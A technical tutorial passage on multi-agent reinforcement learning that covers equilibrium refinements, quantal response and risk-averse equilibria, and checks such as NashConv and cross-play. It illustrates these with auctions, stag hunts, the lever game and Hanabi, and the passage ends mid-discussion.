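Noise makes aliased actions look more settled than they are. If the strong bidder always stays, the difference between the weak bidder's scores for "stay" and "drop" is only accumulated noise, which wanders up and down without limit. The weak bidder will sometimes be almost certain to drop and sometimes almost certain to stay, although it has learned nothing about either. A nearly pure policy is therefore weak evidence that training has finished. Finite time can also be very long, since Cauvin and colleagues' bound on the average wait grows exponentially with the required closeness.

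### Rounding to the most probable action

Many learning methods, including multiplicative weights and PPO with an entropy bonus, approach a pure policy without reaching it. d'Eon and colleagues therefore recommend rounding the learned policy to what they call the modal policy, which always plays the learned policy's most probable action in each situation.

Rounding works well if the policy is already close to a pure equilibrium. Two agents that each play A 98% of the time in the coordination game have a NashConv of 0.38, because each would gain 0.19 by always playing A. After rounding, both always play A and NashConv is zero.

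Rounding fails if the agents are close to a mixed equilibrium. Suppose both players in matching pennies choose heads 51% of the time. The player who wants to match gets 0.0004 on average and could get 0.02 by always playing heads. The other gets −0.0004 and could get 0.02 by always playing tails. NashConv is 0.0196 + 0.0204 = 0.04. Rounding makes both play heads every time, so the second player always loses 1 and could win 1 by switching to tails, which raises NashConv to 2.

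| Learned policies | NashConv before rounding | NashConv after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination game, both play A 98% of the time | 0.38 | 0 |
| Matching pennies, both play heads 51% of the time | 0.04 | 2 |

A simple bound shows when rounding is safe. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game, and suppose that each of n agents has at most a probability δ of ever departing from its modal policy during the game, whatever the others do. Rounding then changes an agent's payoff by at most nδR and the payoff of its best response by at most (n − 1)δR, so NashConv can rise by at most n(2n − 1)δR. In matching pennies R is 2, so the bound is 0.12 if δ is 0.01. At 51% heads, however, δ is 0.49 and the bound is useless. Small probabilities also add up over a long game, so an agent that departs from its most probable action 1% of the time at each of ten decisions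 has a δ of almost 0.1.

The programmer should compute NashConv after rounding, since the analysis will use the rounded policies. But NashConv cannot detect a harmful tie. If an entropy bonus has left the weak bidder dropping with probability close to one half at each price, tiny differences between the probabilities determine whether the revenue after rounding is 10, 20, 30 or 40. The forecast then looks precise even though it is arbitrary.

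### When mixed policies matter

In poker, opponents learn to fold to a player who bets only with strong cards and to call one who bluffs with every weak hand. Good players therefore bluff some of the time, which a pure policy can do only by choosing particular cards to bluff with. d'Eon and colleagues advise users who need randomised bluffing to choose their algorithm carefully. For a two-player zero-sum game, CFR's average policy is a good choice, and rounding it to a pure policy could make it easy to exploit.

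Analysts who study people or companies may doubt that anyone really randomises. An agent in a mixed equilibrium has no reason of its own to randomise with exactly the probabilities that keep its opponent indifferent. In 1973, Harsanyi offered an answer, known as purification, in which each player has small private reasons to prefer one action or another and follows a pure policy based on them. To an opponent who cannot see these reasons, the player seems to randomise.

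In the game of chicken, suppose that swerving costs each driver an extra amount c, which only that driver knows and which is equally likely to be anywhere between −A and A. In the symmetric equilibrium, a driver swerves if c is below a certain threshold. At the threshold, swerving and going straight are equally good, which gives a probability of swerving of

s = (11 + A) / (12 + 2A).

This probability is 86% with A = 1 and 91% with A = 0.1, and it approaches 11/12, its value in the mixed equilibrium, as A shrinks to zero, even though neither driver ever randomizes. Likewise, an analyst who gives simulated bidders several private types can restrict attention to pure policies and still have bidders who are unpredictable to their rivals.

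Purification does not justify the arbitrary mixture produced by a harmful tie. In chicken, the drivers' probabilities approach 11/12 for any smooth distribution of small private costs. In the auction, if the weak bidder has a tiny private cost of staying (negative if it enjoys bidding), it drops at 10 when the cost is positive and holds out to 40 when it is negative. Revenue then averages 25 if the two signs are equally likely and 17.5 if the cost is positive three times out of four, however small the costs are.

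Purification also does not show that agents can learn a mixed equilibrium. If one driver in chicken swerves slightly more than 11/12 of the time, the other gains by swerving less, and the first then has reason to swerve even more. They end up in a pure equilibrium.

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, ask which mixed equilibria agents can learn. In each round, every agent moves a fraction η of the way from its current policy to a smoothed best response. With an entropy penalty, this response is logit choice with temperature β. The penalty keeps its full strength, like a permanent entropy bonus, whereas FTRL's scores keep growing and eventually outweigh its penalty. The agents therefore aim for a point near the equilibrium, and this point gets closer as β falls.

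So and Ma test an equilibrium by measuring how each agent's incentives respond to small changes in the others' policies. In matching pennies, heads becomes more attractive to the first player when the second chooses it more often, but less attractive to the second when the first chooses it more often. Their policies therefore circle the equilibrium, and the smoothing gradually pulls them inwards. In the coordination game, the agents reinforce each other's moves and leave the mixed equilibrium. So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the incentives produce only circling, however the agents scale their responses.

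If this holds throughout a region around a mixed equilibrium, agents that start close enough can get arbitrarily close to it, with an error that shrinks in proportion to T<sup>−1/2</sup> over T rounds. However, they must learn slowly. In matching pennies with β = 0.1, the players spiral outwards unless η is below about 0.02. In the coordination game, no learning rate keeps the agents at the mixed equilibrium if β is below 5.

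For mixed equilibria that pass this test, So and Ma prove that no small joint change of policy would make every agent better off, once we subtract the part of each agent's payoff that its own choices cannot affect. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game gives each agent 5 when both could have 10, so learners are better off avoiding it. The same property is not guaranteed for strict equilibria, as the example of the hare hunters shows.

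Agents with more memory can reach more mixed equilibria. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, let each agent use memory to adjust the payoffs it observes, for example by forecasting how they will change. They prove that for any fully mixed equilibrium that meets a mild regularity condition, some such rule leads to it from nearby starting points, even though no agent knows the others' payoffs. But no single rule works for every game, since they also construct pairs of games where no rule can learn the mixed equilibrium of both. For some equilibria, the extra memory must itself be unstable, so an agent may fail to find a best response even to opponents whose strategies stay fixed.

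## How to rule out equilibria that fail after small mistakes

A pure equilibrium with a NashConv of zero can still depend on every agent playing its part without a single slip. Garrido-Merchán gives a small example:

| | Agent 2 plays c | Agent 2 plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The game has three pure equilibria, (a, c), (b, c) and (b, d), all with a payoff of 1. If agent 2 intends to play c but plays d by mistake 1% of the time, agent 1 gets 0.99 from a and 1.00 from b, so a is no longer a best response and (a, c) fails. Similarly, (b, d) fails if agent 1 sometimes plays a by mistake. Only (b, c) survives, because b yields 1 whatever agent 2 does and c yields 1 whatever agent 1 does. Like the weak bidder's tie, agent 1's tie between a and b is conditional, so even a rare mistake breaks it.

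### What each refinement excludes

A refinement is an extra condition that rules out some Nash equilibria as implausible, such as those that fail when agents tremble. Reinhard Selten introduced one such refinement, trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, in 1975. An equilibrium π is trembling-hand perfect if there is a sequence of policies π<sup>1</sup>, π<sup>2</sup>, … that converges to π, where each π<sup>k</sup> gives every action a positive probability and each agent's policy π<sub>i</sub> is a best response to the other agents' policies in π<sup>k</sup>. This excludes any equilibrium in which an agent uses a weakly dominated policy, such as a or d above.

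One suitable sequence is enough, so an unlikely pattern of mistakes can rescue a bad equilibrium. In the next game, both agents receive the payoff in the cell:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −3 | −1 | −1 |

It is an equilibrium for both agents to play B, because no action gives more than 0 against B. If the partner slips to A with probability p and to C with probability q, A has an expected payoff of p − 3q and B has −q, so A is better only if p is more than twice q. Under uniform trembles, p and q are equal and the equilibrium survives, even though each agent would get 1 if both played A.

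But a partner who slips to C loses 1, while a partner who slips to A loses almost nothing. Proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson proposed in 1978, requires a mistake with a larger loss to be at most ε times as likely as one with a smaller loss, where ε shrinks to zero along the sequence. Slips to C then become negligible compared with slips to A, so A is the better action and both playing B is not a proper equilibrium.

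David Kreps and Robert Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982) applies to games with several steps. Each agent has beliefs about what it cannot see, such as an opponent's cards. In every situation, on-path or off-path, the agent's policy must be optimal given its beliefs and the others' policies. The beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives as the probability of each agent's mistakes shrinks to zero.

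This excludes empty threats. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each firm 1, or start a price war, which costs each firm 1. "Stay out" and "fight any entrant" form a Nash equilibrium, but if the firm did enter, the incumbent would do better by sharing. Training can produce this equilibrium if the firm stops entering before the incumbent has learned to share.

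A sequential equilibrium has to be optimal only in the limit, once the mistakes have vanished. It therefore allows ties that a tremble would break:

| Nash equilibrium | Sequential? | Trembling-hand perfect? | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay out" and "fight any entrant" | no | no | no |
| (a, c) in the first game | yes | no | no |
| Both play B in the second game | yes | yes | no |

Every strict equilibrium passes all three tests, because a small enough chance of a mistake cannot outweigh the definite loss from deviating. Both conventions of the coordination game therefore pass. These refinements deal with occasional mistakes by a partner who follows the same convention, but not with a partner who follows a different one.

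### Training against opponents that tremble

D'Eon and colleagues recommend training agents this way, which requires the programmer to change only the environment, not the learning algorithm. At each step, the environment has probability ε of replacing each agent's chosen action with a random one. Rewards and observations then depend on the actions actually played. A policy gradient learner should record the action it chose and treat any replacement as noise in the environment, because its update uses the probability of that choice. Ordinary exploration usually fades during training, but ε stays fixed throughout. Because the environment also replaces some of an agent's own actions, the agent gets practice in situations that its policy would avoid.

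After training, the programmer freezes the policies and sets ε to zero. This can introduce an error, which has a bound similar to the one for secondary rewards. Let δ be the probability of at least one tremble during a game, and R the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. Trembles change an agent's expected payoff by at most δR, so no agent can gain more than 2δR by switching policies in the original game. This bound soon becomes loose. If two agents each make ten decisions with ε = 1%, δ is already 18%. The programmer should therefore compute NashConv both with and without trembles.

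Low mistake rates make learning slow. In the first game, if agent 2 plays *d* by mistake 1% of the time, agent 1 has to try *a* about 900 times before the difference of 0.01 exceeds three standard errors. At a rate of 0.1%, it needs about 9,000 tries. An entropy bonus can also hide the difference. With a weight of 0.01, agent 1 would still play *a* 27% of the time.

Whether a strict equilibrium counts as brittle depends on the assumed mistake rate. Suppose successful coordination gives a reward of 10, a safe action always gives 9, and an agent that tries to coordinate gets −L if its partner makes a mistake. At a mistake rate of ε, the average reward for trying to coordinate is 10(1 − ε) − εL, which is below 9 only if L exceeds 1/ε − 10. A 1% rate rules out the equilibrium only if L exceeds 90, and a 5% rate rules it out if L exceeds 10. If L is 50, agents trained at the 5% rate will choose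 the safe action and get 9 per game instead of 10 whenever their real partners are reliable.

The programmer also has to specify whether the rate applies to each decision or to the whole game. If coordination takes ten decisions and one mistake ruins it, a 1% rate per decision gives a 9.6% chance of failure. The equilibrium then disappears once L exceeds about 0.5.

### Trembles and the weak bidder

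In the four-price auction, trembles push the weak bidder to stay, while the fee pushed it to leave. Suppose the strong bidder drops by mistake 0.5% of the time at each price. Staying one more round is then worth 0.15 on average at a price of 10, 0.10 at 20 and 0.05 at 30. Without a fee, the weak bidder therefore holds out to 40. (These figures, like the auction, are the author's own.)

With an added penalty of 0.12 for each round in which the weak bidder stays, staying at 10 still gains it 0.03, but staying at 20 would lose 0.02 and staying at 30 would lose 0.07. The weak bidder therefore drops at 20, and the seller receives 20 once the programmer removes the trembles. Neither tie-break gives this result alone, since the penalty leads to a revenue of 10 and the trembles to 40.

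More generally, the weak bidder stays at price P only if the mistake rate times (40 − P) exceeds the fee, so revenue depends on the ratio of the fee to the mistake rate:

| Fee divided by mistake rate | The weak bidder drops at | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Between 10 and 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Between 20 and 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Above 30 | 10 | 10 |

Here the ratio is 0.12/0.005 = 24. Dividing both numbers by a thousand leaves the ratio and the forecast unchanged. The forecast can therefore depend on the relative size of the two perturbations even when both are tiny, so an analyst who uses both should justify their ratio.

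### Quantal response equilibrium

Uniform trembles make all mistakes equally likely, however much payoff they lose. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. Every agent responds to the others by logit choice with the same temperature τ. The logit method for choosing an equilibrium follows these equilibria as τ falls to 0 and selects their limit, which is a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán notes that many self-play programs in effect look for a quantal response equilibrium, because they keep a softmax policy at a fixed temperature.

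Values that include the entropy bonus can be misleading. In one example, three actions are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Lowering the temperature τ from 1 to 0.1 makes the agent choose the best action 99% of the time instead of 51%, yet the value with the bonus falls from 1.68 to 1.0007. NashConv should therefore use the original payoffs.

Garrido-Merchán links uniform exploration to trembling-hand perfection and logit exploration to properness, because logit choice makes mistakes rarer the more reward they lose. But a limit of quantal response equilibria need not even be trembling-hand perfect. In the first game, with τ = 0.01, suppose agent 1 plays a and b with equal probability. Agent 2 then gets 1 from c and only 0.5 from d, so it plays d with a probability of about e<sup>−50</sup>. That is far too rare to give agent 1 a reason to prefer b, so the entropy bonus keeps the two probabilities equal.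 This is a quantal response equilibrium, and it remains one as τ shrinks, although agent 1 plays the dominated action half the time. A fixed 1% tremble by agent 2 would give agent 1 a steady reason to switch to b.

The same thing happens in the auction. The strong bidder loses at least 60 by dropping out, so at τ = 1 it makes this mistake with a probability of at most about e<sup>−60</sup>. That is too rare to break the weak bidder's tie, so the weak bidder's timing depends on the entropy bonus.

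### Selecting a convention for language-model agents

Teams of language models also face an equilibrium selection problem. One model may expect to divide a problem into parts while another expects to debate it, and mixing the two approaches can be worse than either alone. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this helps explain why such teams often fail to beat a single strong model that makes several attempts. They propose using a quantal response equilibrium in which the temperature can vary by agent and situation. They prove that this equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a coupling constant, which measures how strongly the agents' policies affect one another's incentives.

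Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a coordination game that pays 1 for matching on L, 0.7 for matching on R and 0 otherwise. At low temperatures it has three quantal response equilibria. Above a temperature of about 0.261 only one remains, in which both agents mostly play L. Solving the logit equation at that threshold shows that each agent plays L 97.5% of the time and earns 0.95 on average. A simpler condition that they also prove guarantees uniqueness only above 0.425, where the average payoff is 0.75, so an engineer who relies on it would give up a quarter of the best payoff.

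The equilibrium that remains need not be the best one. In the earlier stag hunt, where the payoffs are 4 for stag and 3 for hare, only the hare equilibrium survives above a temperature of about 0.28, because it risk-dominates. Xie and colleagues prove that learners who keep landing on a worse equilibrium lose a fixed amount per round compared with the better one. They also prove that their method keeps total regret bounded, but they measure that regret against the equilibrium the method selects, which may be the worse one.

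The method has two versions. DICE-PC leaves the language models unchanged and learns to set controls such as sampling temperature and access to tools. DICE-FT fine-tunes the models with an entropy bonus on each token, weighted 0.1 or 0.01 depending on how uncertain a reference model is at that token. In most tests, one model coordinated three others by sending them a message of at most 70 tokens and combining their answers.

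Xie and colleagues estimated the coupling constant in a text version of Hanabi, where two unchanged models used a small trained network to choose their moves. The lowest temperature rose above the constant after about 20 iterations, and the margin settled at 0.074. Agents trained without the regularisation bonus kept oscillating, while those trained with it moved steadily towards their target. Agents that debated before each move settled on randomised play with a lasting loss of about 0.14.

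Across six reasoning and planning benchmarks, DICE-PC outperformed comparable methods by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and DICE-FT by 8.5. Estimating the constant on these benchmarks would have taken too much computation, so Xie and colleagues instead monitored how far the policies drifted during training, though they acknowledge that low drift does not prove the equilibrium is unique. The gains therefore support the method as a whole but do not show that selecting a single equilibrium produced them.

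### Risk aversion towards other agents

An agent can also prepare for the mistakes that would hurt it most. Strategic risk aversion does this by replacing the agent's expected payoff with

V<sub>i</sub>(π) = min<sub>p</sub> [ U<sub>i</sub>(π<sub>i</sub>, p) + (1/κ) KL(p, π<sub>−i</sub>) ].

A risk-averse agent can be modelled as facing an imaginary adversary that chooses the other agents' behaviour p to minimise the agent's payoff. The term KL(p, q) = Σ<sub>b</sub> p(b) log[p(b)/q(b)] penalises the adversary for departing from the others' actual policies q, and κ sets how risk-averse the agent is. The minimum, including the penalty, equals −(1/κ) log E[e<sup>−κu</sup>], where u is the agent's payoff and E is the average over the others' actions under q. This is the formula for optimistic learning with the sign of κ reversed. Adding an entropy bonus of weight τ gives the risk-averse quantal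 response equilibrium, which Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi introduced in 2025.

In the stag hunt, an agent with κ = 1 prefers stag to hare only if its partner hunts stag more than 97% of the time, compared with 75% for a risk-neutral agent. If the partner fails to hunt stag 1% of the time, the adversary raises that probability to 36%, because the mistake lowers the agent's payoff so much. The adversary would not change the probability of a mistake that had no effect on the agent's payoff.

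Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, built a learning algorithm on this equilibrium. In each situation, a solver computes the equilibrium from the estimated values of all the agents. They measure regret in each episode as the most any agent could gain by switching to its smoothed best response. With high probability, total regret over K episodes of H steps is at most of order

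L B √(K d³ H³),

ignoring logarithmic factors, plus KH times the approximation errors. Here d is the number of features that describe a situation and the agents' actions, B is the largest possible value including the entropy bonus, and L measures how much errors grow as the algorithm works backwards through the steps. Average regret per episode therefore falls in proportion to 1/√K until only the approximation errors remain. The proof requires rewards and transitions to be linear in known features.

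Gonzales and colleagues also prove that small errors in the estimated payoffs cause only small changes in the policy. Nash equilibria lack this property. In a coordination game that pays 1 for matching on A and α for matching on B, a rule that picks the better equilibrium switches from A to B as α passes 1, so a tiny error can reverse the policy when α is near 1. Gonzales and colleagues call their equilibrium unique by construction, but it cannot be unique at every setting. With very little risk aversion, it is close to an ordinary quantal response equilibrium, and the game that Xie and colleagues analyse has three of those at low temperatures.

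In a stag hunt played on a grid, the less risk-averse agents hunted stag and earned a team return of about 60, while the most risk-averse hunted hare and earned about 20. When partners began to make mistakes, the hare hunters kept nearly all of their return and the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But these losses are relative to each pair's own starting return, and a stag pair would have to lose about two thirds of its return before it earned less than a hare pair.

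The results in the cooking game Overcooked are more convincing, because the algorithms had similar returns with their training partners, apart from the one based on Nash equilibrium, which did somewhat worse. When the partner played a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80% of their return. Risk-neutral agents and the Nash-based ones kept less than 40%. (Anyone who reuses the settings should note that a large risk parameter means more risk aversion in the paper's definition and less in its experiments.)

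Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, apply the idea to teams in which agents share a reward but each agent's effort reduces its own payoff, so one may free-ride on its partner's work. Their example with two robots shows why risk aversion can raise payoffs. The robots push an object towards a target at distance 1, and each robot's payoff falls by half the square of its own effort. Risk-neutral robots push with an average force of 1/3 each, although 2/5 would be better for both. Risk aversion raises the average to 1/(3 − κτ/2), which reaches 2/5 at κτ = 1. At higher values of κτ, the robots push harder than is best for both.

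Qu and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-player games, if κ is above a constant divided by δ², the players' expected costs differ by at most δ at every equilibrium. A free-rider's worst case is that its partner stops working, so a sufficiently risk-averse agent does some of the work itself. In the proof, both players' objectives approach the same worst-case objective as κ grows. The entropy bonus gives that objective a single best policy, so their policies must become similar.

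Their algorithm, SRPO, trains each agent with PPO against its own adversary, which takes over the partners' actions. The adversary learns to lower the agent's return, with a penalty for deviating from the partners' current behaviour. Qu and colleagues prove that a simplified version converges in two-player, one-step games if the entropy weight is large enough. For the earlier stag hunt, their condition requires a weight above about 8.6, which is so high that neither action ever has a probability above 59%. The experiments used weights of 0.1 or less.

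In a small kitchen based on Overcooked, moving reduced an agent's reward by 0.2 and delivering an onion gave the team a reward of 10. In all 30 runs of ordinary PPO, one agent ended up leaving the work to the other, so two free-riders paired from different runs got little done. With SRPO, both agents worked. Their return was higher than under ordinary PPO even with their training partners, and it hardly changed when they were paired with partners from other runs.

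In a chasing game, SRPO agents did slightly worse than PPO agents in training but much better with new partners or a new runner. Warehouse robots trained with SRPO in teams of four also delivered more than those trained with PPO when ten worked together. On a reduced version of Hanabi, both methods did worse with unfamiliar partners, but SRPO's scores fell less. Without a shared adversary, SRPO takes about twice as long to train.

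Qu and colleagues also trained language models to solve school mathematics problems by debate. When they paired models of different sizes, SRPO raised the share of problems that both answered correctly by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain, from 71.0% to 84.8%, came from a pair with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. With an untrained partner from another model family, the trained model's own accuracy rose by 1.7 to 8.5 points. The researchers trained each model only once per method, so their error bars do not include differences between training runs.

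Entropy alone did not make agents reliable with new partners in these experiments. Changing the entropy bonus left ordinary PPO unreliable in both the kitchen and the chasing game, and Gonzales and colleagues found that risk-neutral quantal response agents did no better with new partners than Nash-based ones.

### Which mistakes to assume

Risk aversion still requires choosing a rate. Qu and colleagues set κ to 0.01 in Hanabi, 10 in the kitchen and 20 in the warehouse. Because κ multiplies payoffs, an engineer who multiplies all rewards by ten must divide κ by ten to keep the same behaviour. The kitchen results changed little over a wide range of values of κ, but free-riding returned when κ was too small.

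The form of the mistakes also matters. Under uniform trembles, the strong bidder is as likely to abandon a licence that would earn it 60 as to make a harmless slip, whereas a real company would probably check before withdrawing. Logit choice has the opposite problem, because it makes this mistake too rare to have any effect. Real errors, such as a misread rule or a sudden budget cut, may fit neither pattern and may affect several rounds at once.

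An analyst with records of earlier auctions can estimate how often bidders drop out below their apparent values. Without such records, the analyst can repeat the training with different rates and kinds of mistakes and report how much the forecast changes. A builder faces a different choice, because an agent that prepares for mistakes its partners never make will earn lower payoffs than it could.

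## How to check a trained result

NashConv measures whether any agent in a trained set could get more reward by changing only its own policy. Cross-play measures whether the agents still do well with partners from another training run. Both checks matter because agents can score perfectly on one and fail the other completely.

### The incentive to deviate

Let δ<sub>i</sub>(π) be the most that agent i could gain by switching while the others keep their policies:

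δ<sub>i</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′<sub>i</sub></sub> U<sub>i</sub>(π′<sub>i</sub>, π<sub>−i</sub>) − U<sub>i</sub>(π), and NashConv(π) = Σ<sub>i</sub> δ<sub>i</sub>(π).

No term in the NashConv sum is negative, because an agent can always keep its current policy. A NashConv of 0.1 therefore means that no agent can gain more than 0.1 on average by changing its policy alone. That average covers all of an agent's types, so a type that arises one time in seven and could gain 0.7 adds only 0.1.

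Many papers report "exploitability" instead, but its definition varies. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for games, divides NashConv by the number of agents. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the largest gain by any one agent.

To compute a best response exactly, the programmer freezes the other agents' policies, which leaves a decision problem for one agent, and solves that problem backwards from the end of the game. When the agent cannot tell several situations apart, it must choose one action for all of them, so the calculation weights each situation by how likely chance and the frozen policies make it.

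A bidder in the four-price auction values the licence at 40 and has learned to drop at 10. Its rival is equally likely to be a strong type that always stays or a weaker type that drops at 20. At a price of 30, only the strong type is left, so staying and dropping are both worth 0. At 20, staying wins the licence half the time for a profit of 20, so it is worth 10 on average. At 10, both types stay, so staying is also worth 10. The best response earns 10 and the learned policy earns 0, so δ for this bidder is 10.

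d'Eon and colleagues rounded their policies before computing NashConv, because a pure opponent leaves far fewer replies to search. Even then, in auctions with three bidders and 8,000 to 40,000 distinguishable situations, the search finished within an hour for only 46 of 100 runs of their CFR variant. Rudolph and colleagues got much further in two-player zero-sum games by using a representation about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree. But no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, and no exact method comes near that.

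### When the best response has to be learned

In a large game, the programmer can instead train a new agent against the frozen policies with any single-agent algorithm. A true best response would gain at least as much as this agent, so the agent's gain is a lower bound on δ<sub>i</sub>. Searching only a short list of plausible deviations also gives a lower bound. Either method can therefore show that the policies are not an equilibrium, but can't prove that they are one.

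How far the bound falls short depends on the policy under test. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained a best response that combines a neural network with tree search, and compared it with exact values where these were available. Against random play in Leduc poker, a very small game, it found 4.07 of a possible 4.74, or 86%. In two-player Texas hold'em with restricted bet sizes, they also tried local best response, an older method built on poker-specific rules:

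| Policy under test | Exact NashConv | Learned best response | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |

Each method missed about a third of the possible gain in a case where the other found nearly all of it. No standard correction can therefore be applied, but it helps to run several methods and keep the largest gain. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) does this with three learners, and the two weaker ones found at least 94% of the gain that the strongest found. This agreement is reassuring, although all three could still miss the same deviation.

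Estimating gains from a limited number of games adds a second error, which can make the estimate too high or too low. If three candidate responses gain nothing and each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the largest of the three estimates averages about 0.085. The programmer should therefore test the response with the highest estimate in fresh games before reporting its gain. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* uses its estimate only as a warning, training for up to 25% longer if the estimate exceeds 0.05, and states that the estimate cannot certify an equilibrium.

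Matches against one strong opponent can't replace a test against a best response. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues had an agent trained by policy gradient play one trained with a form of CFR, and the policy gradient agent lost 0.72 per game. A best response to that agent would have won an average of 2.39 per game, slightly more than a best response to a player who acts at random.

### Why a small value can mislead

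Even an exact NashConv close to zero does not mean that play is close to an equilibrium. Consider this game:

| | Agent 2 plays C | Agent 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 1, 1.01 | 1, 1 |

If the agents play B and D, agent 1 would lose by switching and agent 2 would gain 0.01, so NashConv is 0.01. But C is always better than D for agent 2, and A is agent 1's best reply to C. The only equilibrium is therefore (A, C), where both agents play different actions and each gets ten times the payoff. Replacing 1.01 with 1.0001 makes NashConv even smaller without moving the equilibrium. A training run could easily stall at (B, D), because agent 2 gains so little by switching. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) makes the general point that an approximate equilibrium need not have an exact one near it.

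A small NashConv is more informative in some games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a NashConv of ε guarantees that each policy earns at least its equilibrium payoff minus ε against any opponent. If every payoff is a multiple of some fixed amount, the NashConv of pure policies is either 0 or at least that amount, which is 10 in the four-price auction with known values.

### Self-play and cross-play scores

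The self-play score of a training run is the average payoff its agents get with each other. For the cross-play score, the experimenter pairs agents from separate runs and lets them play without further learning. Suppose two agents share a payoff, and let a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> be the policies that agents 1 and 2 learned in run i. If J(a, b) is the average payoff when a plays with b, the cross-play score of runs i and j is

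XP(i, j) = ½ [J(a<sub>i</sub>, b<sub>j</sub>) + J(a<sub>j</sub>, b<sub>i</sub>)].

The cross-play matrix lists J(a<sub>i</sub>, b<sub>j</sub>) for every combination of runs. Here it is for three runs of the coordination game, two of which settled on A and one on B:

| | Agent 2 from run 1 (A) | Agent 2 from run 2 (A) | Agent 2 from run 3 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 from run 1 (A)** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
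| **Agent 1 from run 2 (A)** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 from run 3 (B)** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 10. The other six entries average 3.33, and the difference of 6.67 shows how much the agents owe to their training partners. (Researchers also re-pair competing agents, such as pricing algorithms, and then record each agent's payoff separately.)

### The lever game

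*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced a game that isolates the problem. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They are rewarded only if they pull the same lever, with 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

In a game where two agents score only if they choose the same lever, nine indistinguishable levers score 1 and a tenth scores 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1. Agents from different runs have no reason to settle on the same one, so when paired they match one time in nine and average 0.11. The tenth lever would score 0.9 every time, because it is the only one that agents who haven't trained together can both single out. Agents trained by ordinary self-play avoid it because it scores less than the others.

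| What both agents do | Self-play | Cross-play | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle on one of the nine levers | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Pull the odd lever | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pull any of the ten at random | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.002 |

Once a pair has settled on a lever, an agent that switches alone gets nothing. All ten matching choices are therefore strict equilibria with a NashConv of zero, so the first check cannot distinguish the fragile ones from the robust one. If an agent that pulls lever 3 meets one that pulls lever 7, the NashConv of that pair is 2, since each could gain 1 by switching to the other's lever. But the experimenter has to re-pair the agents to detect this mismatch.

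A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is a good sign only if the scores are high. Agents that pull at random have no gap, yet they do almost as badly as possible.

### The Hanabi failure

Hu and colleagues then showed the same fault in Hanabi. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited supply of hints about colour or number to help each other play cards in the right order. The researchers trained 12 pairs of agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the leading learning method for the game, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from the other pairs.

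The agents had invented private codes. In one run, a hint about a particular colour meant "discard your first card", but a partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card". Self-play scores did not reveal this mismatch. Hu and colleagues tested four variants of the training method. All four scored between 23.9 and 24.1 in self-play, but their average cross-play scores ranged from 2.5 to 22.1.

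Newer algorithms can fail just as badly. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on five-player Hanabi with a small entropy bonus. The agents scored 24.09 in self-play but 0.32 in cross-play, though a larger bonus closed most of the gap.

Good cross-play scores don't guarantee success with people either. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play with a self-play agent that averaged 20.99 with agents trained from other seeds. With the club members, it averaged 9.15. The players were not experts, which explains some of the shortfall, but the same people averaged 15.75 with an agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions.

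### Whether seeds can stand in for implementations

Researchers usually obtain their "strangers" by running one program with several random seeds, which could hide a fault. If the code breaks ties by taking the first item in a list, every run of the lever game may settle on the first lever, and cross-play will be perfect. These agents would still fail to coordinate with agents from another laboratory whose code lists the levers in a different order.

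Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested the substitution in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026). They built 22 implementations of other-play, a method that trains agents to coordinate with strangers, varying details such as the network type, initial weights and learning-rate schedule. Training each implementation with eight seeds gave 176 sets of policies for Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They discarded 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5, because incompetent agents fail with any partner.

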